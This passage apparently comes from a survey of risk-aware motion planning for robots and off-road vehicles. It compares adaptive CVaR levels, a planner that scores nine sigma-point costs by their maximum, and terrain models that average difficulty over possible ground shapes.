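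Other groups adjust the level of caution directly. *DiffCVaR* (2026) notes that a fixed CVaR level can make robots too conservative in dense, moving crowds, and learns to vary the level. *TravSUITE* (2026), a system for off-road vehicles, uses a simpler rule that makes the CVaR of the terrain cost slightly more cautious when the vehicle is above a set speed and slightly less cautious when it is barely moving. Reducing caution gets a stuck vehicle moving again, but the vehicle then accepts more risk where the ground has proved difficult.

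In *Multistep Belief Space Dynamics Learning For Risk-Aware Control*, Gibson, Vlahov and colleagues (2026) drove a full-size off-road vehicle and found that a direct penalty on the uncertainty of its predicted position was hard to tune, because uncertainty is always large at high speed, even in an open field where it is harmless. Their planner instead computes the cost of the predicted state and eight variations around it at each moment of a plan. It can score these nine costs by their mean, VaR, CVaR or maximum, and they used the maximum. A wide spread is then penalised only if the vehicle would touch an obstacle or tip over in one of the nine states. The vehicle slows down near hazards and speeds up in the open, and Gibson and colleagues report that it drives faster and more safely than it did under their earlier hand-written speed limits.

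Taking the maximum is less extreme here than it sounds, because the outer points of the nine always lie two standard deviations from the prediction. The points are not random samples, so extra computing power does not make the score more cautious.

A better model of the ground can matter as much as the choice of risk measure. *ProTrav* (2026) simulated off-road navigation with no weight on uncertainty and with weights corresponding to 80% and 95% one-sided confidence. Even with no weight, its planner kept the vehicle more level, on average and at worst, than the same planner with an older terrain model. The new model calculates how hard each of many possible ground shapes is to cross and then averages the results, while the older model averages the shapes first and then calculates the difficulty. A bump that may or may not be there disappears when the shapes are averaged, so no risk measure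 applied afterwards can account for it.
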